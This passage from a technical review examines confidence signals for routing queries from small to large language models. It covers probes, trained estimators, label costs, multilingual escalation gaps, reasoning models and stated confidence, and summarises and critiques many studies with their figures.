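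Training on benefit also has disadvantages. Escalation changes nothing on most questions, so their target is 0 and they contain less information about which model to prefer. The target would be 0 for 178 of the 250 GSM8K problems described earlier. A benefit estimator also works for only one pair of models. Covering every pair among eight models would require 28 benefit estimators, but only eight correctness estimators, one per model.

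The benefit-trained embedding score was also the most fragile in longer cascades. When Bouchard allowed a third model, its accuracy fell on all five tests, by as much as 2.24 points on SimpleQA, while no free score lost more than 0.13 points. With up to five models, its loss on SimpleQA reached 4.49 points. Overfitting is a likely cause, because the program trained the estimators and chose the thresholds on the same half of the questions. Adding models gave the program more chances to pick a combination that only looked good on that half.

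A separate measurement casts some doubt on the three wins. Bouchard calculated how well each score picks out questions that the current model gets wrong and the next one gets right. The benefit-trained embedding score gave larger gains in the cascades, but it was worse than the best free scores at finding these fixable errors. Its AUROC was 0.72 versus 0.78 on TriviaQA, 0.56 versus 0.60 on MATH and 0.52 versus 0.57 on LiveCodeBench.

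Both results can be true. This AUROC averages over many pairs of models, while the cascades use the pair that looked best at each budget, so the estimator may work well on a few useful pairs and badly on the rest. The AUROC also treats questions where escalation would turn a right answer into a wrong one the same as questions where it wouldn't affect correctness. Telling the two apart raises a cascade's accuracy but not this AUROC.

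### Inside the small model

An activation probe is a small estimator trained on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The simplest probe is the same logistic regression as Nguyen's router, but it uses the activations from one layer of the small model instead of an embedding of the question. Reading the activations at the last token of the question gives a score before the model writes anything. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged and takes little computation once someone has graded the answers. But the probe requires access to the model's weights, and a new small model needs a new probe because its activations mean something different.

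There is good reason to expect a probe to do better than a text embedding, because it uses activations, which depend on what the small model has learned, whereas an embedding is the same whichever model will answer. Activations can also help predict the large model's success, but only indirectly, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. According to Pishehvar and colleagues, a trained probe can use this link substantially better than semantic entropy can.

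The activation router from *LLM Router* ranked unfamiliar questions better than routers based on embeddings of the question's meaning, but still ranked them poorly. The trained P(IK) score of Kadavath and colleagues, which also uses the model's internal state, did much worse on story completion than on trivia. Using activations instead of embeddings therefore reduces the drop in performance on unfamiliar questions but does not eliminate it.

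Fine-tuning can also teach the small model to add a confidence token to its answer, as in Self-REF, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The developer collects the model's own answers, grades them, and trains the model to follow right answers with one special token and wrong answers with another. The program then compares the probabilities of the two tokens, much as it compares YES and NO in self-assessment. The model produces the token after its full answer, so the token can reflect the whole answer without a second prompt. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer must check that the model still answers as well as before. Training on the full text of wrong answers would teach the model to repeat them, so these examples should train only the confidence token.

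An owner with enough labels to fine-tune the small model could also use them to teach it the task. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, did this with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. The model reads a report of a medical trial and classifies the treatment's effect on an outcome as a significant increase, a significant decrease or no significant difference. Li added a layer that gives a probability for each answer and trained the system on 5,279 labelled questions.

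The small model was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test questions. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the three answers equal weight, was 0.925. The much larger Gemma 4 31B, which had no training on the task, scored 0.867. Li had registered the criteria for this comparison on the Open Science Framework before running the test. But the test answers are public, so either model may have seen them during its original training.

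The small model's probabilities distinguished its correct answers from its errors well. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, only 2.6% were wrong. Given the overall accuracy, about 26% of the remaining answers must have been wrong, ten times the rate. Escalation didn't help, even though the probabilities were an excellent signal for it by the usual standards.

In a registered secondary analysis, Li tested escalation on a version of the small model trained on more articles. Replacing the least confident answers with Gemma's lowered estimated accuracy at every escalation rate tested. Li did not calculate a margin of error for the loss, so the result is weak evidence that escalation did harm, but it gives no reason to use escalation. Li therefore released the model without it.

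The released model's figures suggest why this can happen. That model was right on about 74% of its least confident fifth of answers, so Gemma would have to do better than that on the same difficult questions for deferral to raise accuracy. Even a well-trained deferral rule can't gain much from a large model that rarely corrects the small one's errors. Gemma might have done better with examples of the task or with its reasoning mode, which Li switched off.

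### What the labels cost

Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, calculate how many questions a trained router must handle before it recovers the cost of its training data. If C₀ is the cost of running the models on the training questions, C is the cost per question of the best single model, and c is the router's cost per question at the same quality, then the router breaks even after

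C₀ / (C − c)

questions. They applied this to existing benchmarks. On LLMRouterBench, the training data for kNN cost as much as roughly 7,400 calls to the best single model. The router then matched that model's quality at 38% of its cost, which saved about 0.62 of a call per question, so it broke even after 11,900 questions. On another benchmark, MixInstruct, kNN saved less than 2% per question and needed 11.6 million questions to break even.

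Lai and colleagues tested ten existing routers on four benchmarks. In 19 of the 40 cases, the router failed to match the best single model's quality at a lower cost, so it never broke even, and cheaper labels would not have helped.

Where routing does save money, fewer labels can be enough. EmbedLLM reached 99% of its full accuracy with 30% of the training data, and kNN did so with 60%. Lai and colleagues' method, SaveRouter, groups similar questions and runs only a few models on each one, preferring models that look strong or whose performance is still uncertain. It used 33% to 41% of the data and broke even after 5,300 questions on LLMRouterBench, compared with 11,500 for the conventional router that broke even soonest.

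Choosing the same number of models at random broke even sooner still, at 3,800 questions, apparently because the random choices included cheaper models. But the resulting router saved less per question. Over a million questions, it cost 30% of what the best single model would have cost, compared with 24% for SaveRouter. A service that expects heavy use may therefore save more overall by paying more for labels.

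These figures cover only the cost of running the models, not of training the router or grading the answers, and grading can be the larger expense. At Bouchard's prices, running both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 on 985 MATH problems costs about $1.44, and a program can check the results against known answers. Nguyen, who had to pay for a judge model to grade badly formatted responses, estimated $25 per local model for about 1,000 questions. Li and colleagues spent $2,772 on their large models, or 1.7 cents per answer, including about $500 for judging. Their small models needed 1,000 hours on a GPU, or about 16 seconds per answer.

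These sums are small for a business, but comparing trained routers with the best single model overstates their benefit. A service that already has token probabilities can route without a trained estimator, so the additional saving alone has to cover the cost of training. Suppose a trained estimator avoids one more large-model call per 100 questions than mean token negentropy does, at the same accuracy. If each call costs 0.14 cents, as DeepSeek-V3 did on MATH, the saving covers labels costing $1.44 after about 100,000 questions and labels costing $25 after about 1.8 million.

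The choice of training target also affects the cost. To train on correctness, the owner needs graded answers only from the small model, which costs almost nothing to run on a laptop. Training on benefit, the only approach that clearly beat the free scores in Bouchard's cascades, also requires graded answers from the large model. If the provider replaces that model, the owner has to pay for new answers and retrain the estimator.

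## Do the results hold for smaller models, other tasks and other languages?

Nguyen compared log-probability with a trained router on short English questions, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters released in 2024 or earlier. A phone may have room for only a model of about 1 billion parameters, and its owner may write in Bangla or want help with code.

### Models of one billion parameters or less

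Mudgal tested four small models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters on a single consumer computer, combining them with larger models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters to make seven pairs. Each pair answered five sets of questions: yes/no questions, two sets of school science questions, HellaSwag (choosing the right ending for a passage) and WinoGrande (deciding which of two things a sentence refers to).

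The mean token entropy of the small model's answers was below 0.01 bits in 32 of the 35 combinations of pair and test. Some small models appear in several pairs, so there are only 20 different combinations of small model and test. The models typically wrote a few tokens, such as "A" or "Yes", and gave each a probability above 0.999 whether or not the answer was right. Mudgal concludes that token entropy is "blind" at this scale. The only small model with measurable token entropy was Llama-3.2-1B, which reached 0.026 bits on HellaSwag.

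Mudgal instead uses semantic entropy, computed from five sampled answers. The program escalates a question if its entropy is above the average for questions the small model gets right. It estimates that average from 15 labelled examples per test, so the method is not strictly zero-shot. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five tests.

| Small model | Larger model | Small model alone | Routing by token entropy | Routing by semantic entropy |
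|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 40% | 43% | 66% |
| SmolLM2-360M | SmolLM2-1.7B | 38% | 37% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 30% | 32% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 25% | 30% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34% | 30% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 36% | 31% |
| Gemma3-1B | Gemma3-4B | 53% | 52% | 50% |

Routing by semantic entropy raised average accuracy for six of the seven pairs. The exception was Gemma3-1B, which repeated its wrong answers so consistently that, according to Mudgal, the signal never triggered routing.

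The gains depend heavily on the larger model. SmolLM2-360M gained 26 points when paired with Phi-3.5-mini but only 3 when paired with a larger model from its own family, although the confidence signal was the same. Mudgal did not test random routing, which would also gain more from a better large model. On HellaSwag, the program sent 80% of SmolLM's questions to Phi and raised accuracy from 20% to 65%. If Phi alone gets 76% right, sending it a random 80% of the questions would have done just as well.

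Several of the starting accuracies are also implausibly low. WinoGrande has two options per question, yet Qwen2.5-0.5B scored between 5% and 8% on it and Llama-3.2-1B scored zero. On 20 questions, random guessing would score zero about once in a million attempts. The program probably failed to recognise many of the answers. If so, part of the gain from escalation may come from larger models writing answers in a format the program can read.

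Mudgal used 20 to 50 questions per test and describes the findings as exploratory. For six of the seven pairs, every accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each test had 20 questions and a sampling margin of up to about ±22 points. On its own, SmolLM2-360M scored 70% on WinoGrande in one pairing and 40% in the other, a larger difference than most of the gains.

The results for Llama-3.2-1B also go against the main conclusion. Routing by token entropy reached 36% with that model, compared with 31% for semantic entropy, and needed one answer per question instead of five. The five-point difference is within the noise, but it gives no reason to generate extra samples when a model's token entropy does vary.

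### Three tasks in four languages

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, with 42,288 predictions from three pairs of models: Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). The questions were in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and came from Belebele (reading comprehension), SIB-200 (sorting texts by topic) and MMLU-ProX-Lite (a multilingual version of the MMLU-Pro exam questions).

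For each question, the program read the score the model gave to each answer label, such as A or B, as the next token, without having the model write an answer. It converted these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and took the most likely label as the answer. The confidence score is the difference in probability between the two most likely labels.

The AUROC below measures how well low confidence identifies fixable errors. The last column gives the gain over random routing, with its 95% interval, when half the questions are escalated.

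| Test | Small model | Accuracy, small and large | AUROC for fixable errors | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Qwen3 | 49% and 74% | 0.673 | 4.7 (3.5 to 5.8) |
| Reading comprehension | Gemma 3 | 39% and 72% | 0.589 | 2.7 (1.5 to 4.0) |
| Reading comprehension | Llama 3.2 | 37% and 63% | 0.574 | 1.4 (0.3 to 2.5) |
| Topics | Qwen3 | 75% and 84% | 0.801 | 3.5 (1.9 to 5.2) |
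| Topics | Gemma 3 | 54% and 86% | 0.609 | 2.5 (0.1 to 5.0) |
| Topics | Llama 3.2 | 57% and 83% | 0.704 | 5.6 (3.2 to 8.0) |
| Exam questions | Qwen3 | 21% and 29% | 0.499 | −0.2 (−1.1 to 0.8) |
| Exam questions | Gemma 3 | 16% and 26% | 0.488 | −1.0 (−2.1 to 0.1) |
| Exam questions | Llama 3.2 | 15% and 24% | 0.544 | 1.1 (0.1 to 2.2) |

The average AUROC was 0.612 for reading comprehension, 0.705 for topics and 0.510 for exam questions. On the first two tests, routing by confidence beat random routing for all three model families, with gains similar to those Nguyen found with larger models. Qwen3 had the best AUROC on topics but gained less than Llama 3.2 because its larger model was only 9 points more accurate than its smaller one.

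Hossen and colleagues attribute the failure of routing on exam questions to small models being confident but wrong. Among the most confident fifth of answers, the error rate was still 63% for Qwen3, 77% for Gemma 3 and 86% for Llama 3.2. They conclude that confidence does not reliably indicate correctness on this test. That is too strong for Qwen3, which was right on 37% of its most confident fifth but only 21% overall. Even if that fifth had consisted entirely of English questions, Qwen3's best language, its average accuracy in English would predict only 30%, so its confidence does contain some information about correctness. Routing may have failed anyway because the larger Qwen3 also did best on the questions where the smaller one was most confident.

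Lucky guesses, which may also have held down the AUROC of Nguyen's models on MMLU-Pro, could explain much of the rest. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) calculates the highest AUROC a signal can reach if a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If a is the accuracy and c the chance of a lucky guess, the model knows a share K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the answers. The limit is then

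highest AUROC = ½ + K / (2a)

With ten options per question, this limit is about 0.68 for Llama 3.2 and 0.70 for Gemma 3, because most of both models' right answers would be lucky guesses. Lucky guesses by the larger model also create "fixable" errors that no signal could predict. The exam results are therefore weak evidence that confidence fails on reasoning in general. Confidence routing did help Nguyen's larger models, which got more than a third of the MMLU-Pro questions right.

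The savings were small because the models in each pair were close in size. The smaller Qwen3 and Llama models took about 41% as long as the larger ones, so a cascade can save time only if it escalates fewer than about 59% of questions of average length. At 25% escalation, confidence routing cut the running time by 29% for Qwen3 and 28% for Llama. At 50%, it saved only 3% and 1%, and the Llama cascade used slightly more energy than the larger Llama model alone. Random routing at 50% saved more time, 10% and 7%, because low-confidence questions tended to be longer.

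### Entropy of generated text and the margin between labels

Mudgal found token-level signals useless near 1 billion parameters. Hossen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.80 on topics for Qwen3, but this is the best of their nine results, and at 1.7 billion parameters the model is larger than any of Mudgal's small models. The studies disagree less on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which both tested. Llama was the only model with measurable entropy in Mudgal's test, and Hossen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.704 for it on topics. Their AUROC for Gemma was 0.609, which is weak but better than chance.

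The two programs also measured different things. Mudgal's averaged entropy over every token of a generated answer, so tokens that are almost certain lower the average even when the model is unsure of the answer itself. For example, if a model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, the entropy at that position is 0.47 bits, but averaging it with four almost certain tokens reduces it to 0.09. Hossen's program used only the probabilities of the valid labels at the position of the answer label.

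But dilution cannot explain entropies as low as Mudgal's. The average over five tokens can fall below 0.01 bits only if the answer letter has a probability above 99%. The mismatch between Mudgal's token entropies and sampled answers, described earlier, also suggests a possible measurement problem.

The signal can also be useful even if its average is near zero. Suppose every right answer has an entropy of 0.0001 bits and every wrong one has 0.001. Both values round to 0.00, yet the AUROC is a perfect 1. Mudgal looked at the level of the entropy and thresholds, while Hossen and colleagues escalated a fixed share of questions, which only requires a ranking. Mudgal's thresholds were also fragile. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly would get about three of the 15 labelled examples right, and the threshold would be the average of those three.

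The prompt may also matter. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, which used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised the average AUROC of token probability from 0.549 to 0.722.

Neither Mudgal nor Hossen and colleagues compared the two scores on the same answers, though this would only require saving the probabilities at the label position. Until someone does, the margin between labels is the better-supported choice for multiple-choice questions. The margin does not apply to free text, which has no fixed set of labels.

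### Which languages get the larger model

If a router ranks questions in several languages together, it can escalate questions in some languages much more often than in others. When Hossen and colleagues escalated half of all questions, the gap in escalation rates between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3.4 to 30.3 percentage points. The largest gap was for Qwen3 on reading comprehension, where the router escalated 28% of the English questions and 59% of the Hindi ones.

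In that case it made sense for the router to treat the languages differently. The small Qwen3 model answered 72% of the English questions correctly, compared with 39% to 43% in the other languages. Switching to the larger model raised accuracy by 16 percentage points in English and by 27 to 30 points in the other languages. With Llama 3.2, however, low confidence led the router to escalate 68% of the Bangla questions and 42% of the English ones, although the larger model added only 23 points in Bangla, compared with 36 in English.

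Hossen and colleagues also tested equal quotas, in which the program ranks the questions within each language and escalates the same share from each language. This removes the gap by design. The method needs no labelled answers, but the program must identify the language.

Equal quotas had little effect on overall accuracy. In seven of the nine cases, the difference from a joint ranking was within the margin of error. With Qwen3, accuracy fell by 0.69 points on reading comprehension and rose by 0.38 on exam questions. English gained 1.35 points because its queries had been escalated least often on average, while the other three languages lost between 0.26 and 0.56 points.

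Using quotas to give every language the same share of large-model calls did not make results more equal. The accuracy of the worst-served language fell in five of the nine cases, by up to 1.8 points, and rose in only one. Quotas suit an owner who wants equal access to the larger model. To help the weakest language most, the owner would need labelled answers in each language to measure where escalation adds the most accuracy.

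### Newer models and the effect of size

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) compares three recent small models with two much larger ones. The models gave free-text answers to three sets of questions, on common misconceptions, academic subjects and medicine. For the results below, the researchers sampled four answers to each question, kept the one with the highest mean log-probability, and averaged the figures over the three sets.

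| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 0.64 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (about 4B) | 37% | 0.63 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 29% | 0.63 |

Accuracy falls by half from the top of the table to the bottom, but AUROC shows no such trend. Kapikiran and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a comparison that also includes scores in which the model judges its own answers. For each model and question set, they plot the best of several scores, chosen on the same questions used to measure it. This makes every model look better than it is, but the log-probability results do not have this problem.

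These AUROCs are lower than most of Nguyen's, so there is no sign that zero-shot confidence predicts correctness better in newer small models. The two studies can't be compared directly, though. Kapikiran and colleagues left the answer options out of their prompts, and some exam questions are hard to answer without them. They also used GPT-OSS-120B to grade all the models' answers, including its own.

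Size also had a limited effect in other comparisons. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports AUROCs, averaged over seven tasks, of 0.806 for Qwen3 4B and 0.810 for Qwen3 30B. For Gemma 3, the AUROC rose from 0.749 at 4 billion parameters to 0.786 at 12 billion. Size may matter more below 4 billion parameters. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters checked its own answers more reliably than one with 1.5 billion. It also found that reliability could differ between models of similar size from different families.

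Training can also damage the confidence signal in a very small model. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained with SDFT gave a confidence of 1.0 although nearly half its answers were wrong. A version trained to report its confidence more accurately gave an average confidence of about 0.3 but got roughly 58% of its answers right. That gap of about 28 points is poor calibration, although the paper describes the result as a faithful reflection of the model's limits.

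Newer models may also be more sensitive to the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* covers two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, and three older ones. On two multiple-choice tests, changing only the prompt used to measure token probability changed the AUROC by 0.17 and 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B, but by at most 0.05 for the other four models. Anyone who replaces an old small model with a new one should therefore retest the signal with the prompt the service will use.

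### Long answers, code and agents

The best method seems to depend on answer length. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero-shot methods on models that take images as well as text. On short answers, token entropy nearly matched the best method with a fraction of the compute. P(True) was best on answers of about a sentence, and kernel language entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, had the best AUROC on long ones. AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.74 across methods but only from 0.67 to 0.75 across twelve models, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of model.

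Code completion adds a time limit because the programmer is waiting for a suggestion. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) describes a cascade that measures the small local model's confidence by the average probability of its first few tokens. This saves time because the system can call the large cloud model before the local one has finished. However, the average may not reflect an error several lines later, so the system also uses the programmer's reaction to the local model's suggestion to decide whether to call the cloud model.

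*SynConfRoute* (2026) uses a similar rule as a baseline, based on the first three tokens and with a threshold set on 200 example tasks. For whole programs, the best evidence is still Bouchard's small gain on LiveCodeBench, though his cascades often started with larger models.

Confidence routing gives similarly modest gains when the task is picking out names in text. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) took the half of documents that a small recognition model was least certain about and sent them to a larger model on the same device. It measured F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of reported names that are correct. Confidence routing improved F1 over random routing by 0.021 on news, 0.016 on a standard benchmark and 0.004 on social media posts. Only the gain on news was larger than the margin of error. These specialised models label text instead of generating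 it, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models.

Routing had even less room to improve on Li's specialised model for medical trials. The larger Gemma model corrected its answers to only 37 of 1,218 questions, so a perfect router could have added at most 3 percentage points.

Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are harder to assess because one bad step can spoil the rest. *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026) adds stored memories to an agent's prompt and escalates when the response's mean log-probability is too low. The threshold is lenient, especially for long responses, because it accepts any response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 22%.

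Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, route each reasoning step separately. Before each step, their method uses the small model's token scores to decide which model should write it. On AIME, a mathematics competition, they report up to 20% higher accuracy than the large model alone with 48% less computation. The 20% gain is their best result, and a typical gain may be much smaller. They also tested the method on planning tasks and on questions that require several facts. It could suit long tasks because the large model doesn't have to redo the whole answer when one step is difficult.

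### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models can write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer, and that answer often already appears in the reasoning. The answer tokens may then have a high probability simply because they repeat earlier text, even if the reasoning was wrong.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a sharp loss of this kind in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. It rated each confidence measure on how well it picks out answers to reject, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On identifying pet breeds, mean token entropy scored 0.735 with the ordinary version of the model and 0.086 with the reasoning version. On visual mathematics problems, its score fell from 0.413 to −0.056. The measure based on agreement between sampled answers improved with reasoning and had the best average score.

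For text models, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that agreement ranked answers slightly better with reasoning switched off. At 8 billion parameters, the AUROC of agreement on familiar kinds of questions was 0.952 without reasoning and 0.918 with it. On unfamiliar kinds, it was 0.869 without reasoning and 0.805 with it. But agreement did better without reasoning on only three of the five datasets, so the difference is uncertain. Even at 0.805, agreement is a useful signal with reasoning on, though it requires several long answers to each question.

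When models reason before answering, confidence stated in words may lose less of its usefulness than token probability does. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence ranked answers better than a calibrated answer-token score in four of seven tests with reasoning models. Without reasoning, the token score was consistently better. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning in small models can raise confidence without a matching rise in accuracy, at least on problems designed to mislead.

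The loss does not always occur. *Believe Your Model* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.80 for Qwen3-8B and 0.88 for DeepSeek-R1-8B on AIME problems, both with reasoning. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was about 0.77 with or without reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions, the AUROC for DeepSeek-R1-8B fell to 0.72. A confidence score that works well on mathematics may therefore not work as well on other subjects, even with the same model and reasoning mode.

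## What happens when a small model is asked how sure it is?

Some services return only a model's text, without token probabilities. A router can still ask the small model to judge itself, either before it answers ("Can you answer this?") or afterwards ("Is this answer right?"). The replies may look alike, but the first is an estimate of the chance that the model will answer correctly, and the second is an estimate of the chance that the answer it gave is correct.

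### Expected accuracy and the correctness of one answer

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability calibration, in which a score matches the model's expected accuracy over many attempts, from response calibration, in which it matches the correctness of a single answer. For example, if a model samples its answers and gets a question right in six attempts out of ten, the best estimate of its chance of success before it answers is 60%. Once it has written an answer, the best possible estimate is 100% if that answer is right and 0% if it is wrong.

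They measure both with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a score and its target, so lower is better. If s is the score for a question and μ is the chance that a sampled answer is right, the average error against single answers is

mean of (s − correctness)² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

where correctness is 1 or 0. In the example, a pre-answer score of 0.6 has no error against expected accuracy but an average error of 0.24 against single answers. No pre-answer score can remove that remainder, because it has to be the same for the six right answers and the four wrong ones. At temperature 0 the model always gives the same answer, so μ is 0 or 1 and the difference disappears.

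The remainder is often small. Yang and colleagues' results imply that for Qwen3-8B it averages about 0.05 on TriviaQA and 0.12 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A model that knew its own abilities perfectly would therefore lose little on trivia by judging itself before it answered.

Small models are far from that limit. Yang and colleagues asked three models to state, before answering each question, the probability that they could answer it correctly. The table compares the Brier score of these replies against expected accuracy with the score of a program that always states 50%, calculated from the same results.

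| Test | Qwen3-8B | Always 50% | gpt-oss-20b | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SimpleQA | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| GSM8K | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| MATH | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AIME | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| MMLU | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPQA | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The two small models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, did better than a constant estimate of 50% only on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. A model that states high confidence on every question would produce this pattern, since its estimate would be nearly right on tests where it gets most questions right and far too high on the rest. The larger gpt-oss-20b did better than the constant estimate on all seven tests.

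Yang and colleagues also tried self-assessment, which measures confidence by the model's probability of answering YES instead of a number it states. This improved Olmo's Brier scores on four tests but made Qwen's worse on all seven. These results don't rule out routing by either signal, because the Brier score penalises poor calibration even when the signal ranks answers well.

### Near-maximum figures at 3 to 9 billion parameters

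Stated confidence also ranks answers poorly in small models. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 TriviaQA questions and prompted them to state their confidence as a percentage after each answer. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters and included the Qwen and Llama models that Nguyen used. On average, 91.7% of the stated figures were 95% or higher, although five of the models got only 59% to 76% of the questions right.

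The AUROC of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.683 for Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen's log-probability scores had AUROCs of 0.717 to 0.833 on TriviaQA, though with different prompts and a different sample of questions. Ties make stated confidence even harder to use. If 92% of answers share the top figure and the owner wants to escalate 40% of questions, the owner can use stated confidence to select only 8% of the questions and must pick the other 32% at random.

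Cacioli also tried a scale of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models, probably because the prompt told the model to classify "the answer above" without asking for an answer. The result is therefore not evidence that phrases work worse than numbers.

A similar scale worked better when the model already had an answer to rate. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, put Gemma 3 27B's earlier answer in a new prompt and asked for a confidence class. The model used both ends of the scale, and its AUROC was 0.71. Gemma 3 27B is also at least three times as large as any model Cacioli tested, so the improvement could come from its size or from the prompt.

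Evidence is mixed on whether to ask for confidence separately from the answer. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that asking separately significantly reduced overconfidence on MMLU and GPQA, in tests that included the much larger GPT-4o. But Tian and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3.5 had a lower calibration error when it gave its answer and confidence together. An owner would have to test both prompts on their model, and asking separately requires another call.

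### Training Gemma 3 4B to report its own success rate

Training might make a model's stated confidence more informative. Cacioli (2026) tried this in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* with Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on trivia before training. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set a target confidence for each question based on how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model to write its most common answer followed by the target confidence.

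Cacioli's preregistered plan was to train the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered decision rule, these results meant stopping.

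In an unplanned follow-up, he dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. AUROC on 1,000 new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not from practice in writing percentages. The trained model almost always gave its confidence as 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it marked 5% and 77.1% of those it marked 95%.

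Accuracy still fell to 49.7%. The wrong answers in the new training data probably did not cause the drop, since accuracy had fallen just as far when the data contained only right answers. For a router, though, the accuracy of the answers it keeps matters more than overall accuracy. The trained model gave about half its answers 95% confidence, and 77% of those were right. Before training, the entropy of the model's first token had an AUROC of 0.701. If the entropy scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, about 71% of the more confident half of the original model's answers would be right. The trained model could therefore route better at a 50% escalation rate even though it answers worse overall.

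Cacioli reports that the trained model recovers 77.5% of the ten-sample score's AUROC (0.774 against 0.999), but because chance is 0.5, it recovers only about 55% of the improvement over chance. The 0.999 also appears to come from counting right answers, which requires an answer key. A program without one can count only matching answers, so it would miss mistakes the model repeats. The method is therefore closer to the trained P(IK) of Kadavath and colleagues, written out as text, than to self-consistency.

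Cacioli's baseline, a linear probe trained on the model's activations for the same 2,000 questions, is a better option for most model owners. It had an AUROC of 0.805 at the last layer and 0.837 at the middle layer, and it left the model's answers unchanged. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also read its activations, so the main reason to train a model to state its confidence is to show that figure to a person or to a program that receives only text.

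The trained model's accuracy also rose by 23 percentage points on MMLU, which was not in the training data. Training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have taught it that much about exam subjects. After training, the model wrote its answers in a different format, and Cacioli used a different parser for each version of the model, so the gain may largely come from format. He used one model and one random seed, and he describes the whole second experiment as exploratory.

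### What the activations contain

On the same questions, the probe scored 0.805 and Gemma's stated confidence scored 0.554, which is good evidence that the activations contain information about correctness that the stated figures leave out. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied this gap in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They used separate prompts to request only an answer, only the model's confidence that it could answer, and both together.

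Miao and Ungar trained a linear probe on activations from the answer-only prompt to predict how often the model was right in 50 attempts at a question. On Qwen2.5-7B before instruction tuning, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions. Another probe, trained on the confidence-only prompt, explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likely accuracy separately from the confidence it will state, and that it does not use information it already has when it states that confidence.

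The small cosine is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and with that many, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two probes with very different weights can also give correlated results, because many activations rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar's other method subtracts the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence cases, does the same for accuracy, and compares the two differences. With the confidence-only prompt, the cosine between them was as high as 0.26, a modest overlap.

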